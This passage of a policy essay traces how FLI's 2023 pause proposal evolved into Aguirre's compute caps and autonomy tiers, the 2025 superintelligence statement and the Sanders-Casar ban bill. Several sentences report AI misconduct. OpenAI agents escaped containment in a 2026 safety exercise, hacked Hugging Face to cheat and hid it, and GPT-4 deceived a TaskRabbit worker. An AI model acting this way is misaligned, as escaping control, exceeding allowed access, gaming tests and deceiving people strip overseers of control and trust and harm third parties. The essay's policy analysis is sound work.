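The tutoring evidence is harder to interpret. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Google and its partner Fab AI ran with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. The two organisations asked teachers to use Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations across all students in the classes assigned to Gemini, whether or not they used it. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) equates this to more than a year of typical progress and reports that the stronger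 students gained most.

Google does not publish Gemini's training compute, but any version it was offering by then was stronger than the original GPT-4. The trial can't show whether the students needed that extra ability, though an earlier World Bank trial in Nigeria suggests they may not have. Secondary students there practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. GPT-4 was therefore good enough to produce a substantial gain, but the two trials don't show that the models teach equally well, because the subjects, tests and students were different.

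None of these cases clearly needed a model larger than GPT-4, which is good evidence for FLI's later claim that most of the benefits don't require far more powerful systems. Ng still has a point about quality, because some of the tools use models that are better than GPT-4, and a strict limit on capability would have delayed them. How much that matters depends on the length of the pause. A six-month delay to a better tutor or medical assistant would have been a real loss, but students and doctors could have used GPT-4 in the meantime. The loss from a permanent limit would be far greater, especially if MIRI is right that general intelligence helps with some medical problems.

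### Whether a pause would stay limited

LeCun supported regulating products but said that delaying research and development looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. That objection would be fair against a ban on AI research, which FLI had not asked for. Later in the same conversation, LeCun weakened his own objection by saying that GPT-4 and whatever else OpenAI was putting out were product development, not research. If so, a pause on GPT-4's successor would have delayed a product and left research largely unaffected.

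LeCun and FLI still disagreed about when to intervene. LeCun would have let companies build a system, try it on a small scale and stop deployment if it caused harm. FLI wanted them to stop before training, because it thought developers could not reliably predict or control what they were making.

Ng said that putting more effort into AI safety would be more constructive than proposing a "blanket pause". The phrase misdescribes the letter, although Ng had summarised its request accurately at the start of the conversation.

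In a comment under Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Henry Kautz called it "wishful thinking" to expect a government moratorium to stay limited to six months or to language models. He predicted years of "crushing defunding" for AI research in the United States and Europe while China pressed ahead.

The letter gives some support to Kautz's doubts about the length of the pause, since FLI asked for "at least" six months. Villasenor expected people to argue, as the end date approached, over whether to extend the moratorium, lift it or write new rules. But Kautz didn't explain why a rule against a few enormous training runs would lead governments to cut research budgets. Governments could just as easily spend more on academic research and on safety, as FLI wanted.

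Nobody has tested Kautz's prediction, because no government imposed the moratorium, but one of the precedents FLI cited offers some evidence. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. This halted 21 projects, and officials later made exceptions for ten of them. The pause lasted more than three years and at first stopped work that officials later decided should continue, much as Kautz would expect. But it did not spread to the rest of virology, and the exceptions narrowed it over time.

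Later in 2023, Manheim tried to address such fears by listing what a moratorium would not cover. He saw widespread agreement that companies would not have to withdraw current systems and that academics could continue research with existing models. Safety research could also continue if it did not involve building dangerous systems, as could work on systems that their developers had reasonably shown to be low-risk.

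Most of this matches the letter, but Manheim's condition for low-risk systems is stricter than FLI's exemption. Under the letter, a team training a small weather model would not have to show that the model was safe before continuing. Manheim might require some demonstration, though he admitted that its form was unclear.

Manheim also thought a fixed policy would soon be out of date, so regulators should be able to restrict new kinds of dangerous model and relax the rules once experts agreed that a kind was safe. He wanted governments to monitor systems larger than GPT-3, and to pass laws banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. Kautz could take this as confirmation that a moratorium would expand beyond its original terms. The regulators could also narrow it, but nothing in Manheim's plan guarantees that they would.

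## How FLI has redrawn the line since 2023

For the letter's first anniversary, FLI published an article by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, about what to build in place of giant models. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that there was "no reason to believe" that benefits such as better healthcare and scientific discovery needed "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems". He wanted investment to go to "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems that solve specific global challenges".

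"No reason" is too strong, since a better general model can make a better tutor or medical assistant. Aguirre's call for investment, which is easy to misread as a call for narrow AI alone, presumably covers both narrow systems and general-purpose systems that people can control. If so, a successor to GPT-4 could be acceptable if its developer could control it, whereas the letter would have paused any more powerful successor.

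### Aguirre's compute caps

Aguirre worked out the details in a long essay, first published in November 2023 and heavily revised by March 2025. In the revised version, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than people, general-purpose and able to act on its own, and build powerful tools instead. In the earlier version he wrote that these were his own opinions and not FLI's official position, though he thanked Tegmark, among others, for comments.

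In 2023 he relied mainly on size. He considered limits based on a system's capabilities or risk, but thought these would be complicated to define and enforce. A cap on compute was simpler, so he proposed one for training and another for how fast a finished model runs. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap. Companies would also have to register every run above a hundredth of it, and the chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep working. An international agency would later take over enforcement.

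Aguirre left the figures open in that version, but a footnote gives 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for running a model as examples. The training figure is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so that cap would have been stricter than the letter, which let labs keep training models as powerful as GPT-4. Registration would have started at 10^23 FLOP. Evo 2's developers would have had to register the largest version of their DNA model but could still have trained it.

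By 2025, FLI's caps were 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. The training cap is about 48 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. The letter would have paused models like Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but even Grok-3 used less than half the training compute the new cap allows.

The cap on running speed is 10,000 times the earlier example, and reasoning models probably account for much of the difference. By Aguirre's estimate, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed something like 10^20 to solve a set of puzzles as quickly as a competent person. The old figure would have slowed o3 to a crawl. The new one leaves room for a great many copies of a simpler model:

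10^20 ÷ (3 × 10^15) ≈ 33,000

A company could therefore run about 33,000 copies of the original GPT-4, each at roughly human speed, as one connected system without reaching the cap.

The training total covers more than the final run. In the 2023 version, it already included the compute used to prepare the data and to create any existing network that goes into the new one. In the 2025 version, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the model it was distilled from, so a company can't get below the cap by training a small model on the outputs of a huge one. The letter had no such rule. The rule doesn't account for better algorithms, however, and Aguirre accepts that these may force governments to lower the cap or may make compute "largely irrelevant" as a measure.

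### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the 2025 version, Aguirre calls a compute cap a "somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He thinks a hard cap can probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but unless it is quite low it is unlikely to stop less extreme systems that could still cause great harm. For those he adds a test based on three properties:

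- Autonomy is independence of action. A chatbot that gives advice has little of it, while an agent that carries out a long task without supervision has a lot.
- Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks.
- Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks.

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination he defines as artificial general intelligence (AGI). His five risk tiers depend mostly on how many of these properties a system has.

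| Tier | Systems covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None for training; possible approval before use, depending on the risk |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before use |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan before training; much stronger safety guarantees before use |
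| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, belongs in tier 1 because it is extremely good at that task but does little else and takes no actions of its own. GPT-4 probably belongs there too, because it is general but mostly acts only when instructed, and Aguirre places it below the models he considers competitive with people. The model at which FLI drew its line in 2023 would therefore be treated the same way as a narrow scientific tool.

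Some current agents belong in a much higher tier. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). These agents were plainly autonomous. Their underlying model was probably also general and expert-level, which would put them in tier 3 even if the model took far less than 10^27 FLOP to train.

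Because regulation is slow, Aguirre wants to change liability first. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and in some cases personal criminal liability, and judges could order them to stop. Developers of other systems could claim a "safe harbour" and pay only if they were at fault. His examples of these other systems are a self-driving car, a personal assistant of limited ability, and a highly capable general system that is largely unable to act independently.

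Aguirre's scheme is more lenient than FLI's policy brief of April 2023, which proposed strict liability for general-purpose systems. Under his scheme, generality alone does not trigger strict liability. His "tool AI" can include a general-purpose model about as capable as an ordinary person, as long as its developer can guarantee control over it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not mention size, and it welcomes innovative AI tools. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio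 and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The ban FLI called for in 2025 covers only superintelligence, which did not yet exist, so it exempts far more than the 2023 letter did. A company could train a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 and turn it into an agent, provided the result fell short of superintelligence. But the ban is stricter in that it has no end date, whereas the letter asked for a pause of at least six months on the next models.

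Labs would also find it harder to know when they have to stop. In 2023, FLI complained, among other things, that giant models develop abilities nobody predicted. A developer who can't predict a model's abilities can't be sure before training that it will fall short of superintelligence, so a ban on developing superintelligence needs some earlier warning sign. Aguirre's compute cap supplies one, but the statement leaves governments to choose which sign to use.

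Politicians have used both of FLI's texts to support proposals with a different scope. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill that quotes the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement and would stop the construction of new AI data centres. Companies can use these centres to train or run small models as well as giant ones, and tools as well as agents, so the bill would hold back much AI work that neither text covered.

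### Whether the newer line is easier to draw

Aguirre says that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI than for compute, and that people won't agree on whether or when AGI exists. "Human-level" is a poor guide because people differ enormously in ability, and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at planning. Companies can also choose definitions that suit them. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

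Generality is probably the easiest of his properties to judge. Regulators can ask whether a system does anything useful outside its task, as the European Commission's examples of chess and transcription models show. The answer is also fairly stable, because a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on new work. Giving AlphaFold a web browser, for example, would not enable it to write legal contracts.

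Autonomy is much less stable because it depends on what a company builds around a model. Software that lets a chatbot search the web, run programs and check its own work can turn it into an agent, perhaps without any new training. OpenAI began adding such software to GPT-4, in the form of plugins, within weeks of releasing it. On Aguirre's scale, an autonomous GPT-4 would move from tier 1 to tier 2. An expert-level chatbot would move from tier 2 to tier 3, which requires an approved safety plan before training begins, but its training would already be over.

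To deal with this, regulators could classify a model by what others could easily turn it into. That would be safer, but few general-purpose models would then qualify for the safe harbour for passive tools. Alternatively, regulators could trust developers to keep their models passive. But Aguirre acknowledged in his 2023 version that users can probably remove the safeguards from a powerful model once its developer releases it for anyone to modify, so he wanted strong restrictions on such releases. A developer's own containment can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents got out during the July exercise.

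Several permitted systems might also together amount to a prohibited one. Aguirre conceded in 2023 that enough carefully designed networks, connected in the right way, might produce superhuman AI. He expected the combination to be easier to manage than a single giant network if its designers made it possible to monitor. His limit on running speed helps because it covers a whole connected system, but at 10^20 FLOP per second it still allows tens of thousands of GPT-4s to work together.

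These problems are the best argument for keeping a compute cap alongside the tiers. Aguirre wants definitions to be "as crisp as possible" for anything governments ban outright, but accepts grey areas for systems they only manage. In his scheme, the outright ban therefore still depends on compute, while autonomy, generality and intelligence mostly determine how much oversight and liability a developer faces. Misjudging a system's tier could still have serious consequences, particularly where criminal liability is at stake, but it would not normally make the system illegal to build.

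### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would instead use capabilities to decide what is illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued before the full text, defines superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The law would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

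Matching people on many tasks is a much lower standard than outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and by late 2026 some models arguably met it. The sponsors may have noticed this by the time they released the bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill's target as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, with no mention of matching it.

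The greater difficulty is the bill's separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

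Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use, and its best evidence comes from the sponsors. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

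Read broadly, the bill's other traits could cover even older systems, including GPT-4, which deceived the TaskRabbit worker, and the drug-design model that FLI cited in its FAQ. Possessing either would then be a crime. The letter did not seek to restrict either model. Aguirre's tiers would not prohibit them either, because his only outright ban is on systems above a compute cap.

The closest the sponsors came to replying was in September, two months before the objection. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. He is right that the bill would not cover everything, since a weather model or a program that reads X-rays would have none of the listed traits, but that doesn't help the developer of a current frontier model.

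Sanders and Casar may well intend to restrict such models. In a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control", and the sponsors cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason to act. Under their plan, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and only superintelligence itself would have to be destroyed, which suggests they expected some existing models to survive in a weaker form. The plan is still much harsher than a pause on training, since penalties run up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

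Some people who wanted stronger regulation thought the proposal went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who had signed the 2023 letter, supported an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. He was writing after the bill was announced but before its text came out. He also reproduced a post by Andrew Curran, with 309,000 views, that said "All AI development in the United States will be paused." Many people had misread FLI's letter in the same way.

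By November Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That bill would not affect most of what the larger bill threatens, including narrow models that could help design weapons. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, but Reason notes that it uses the term once and never defines it. Researchers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so Congress would have to decide how much of the work AI can do before the ban applies.
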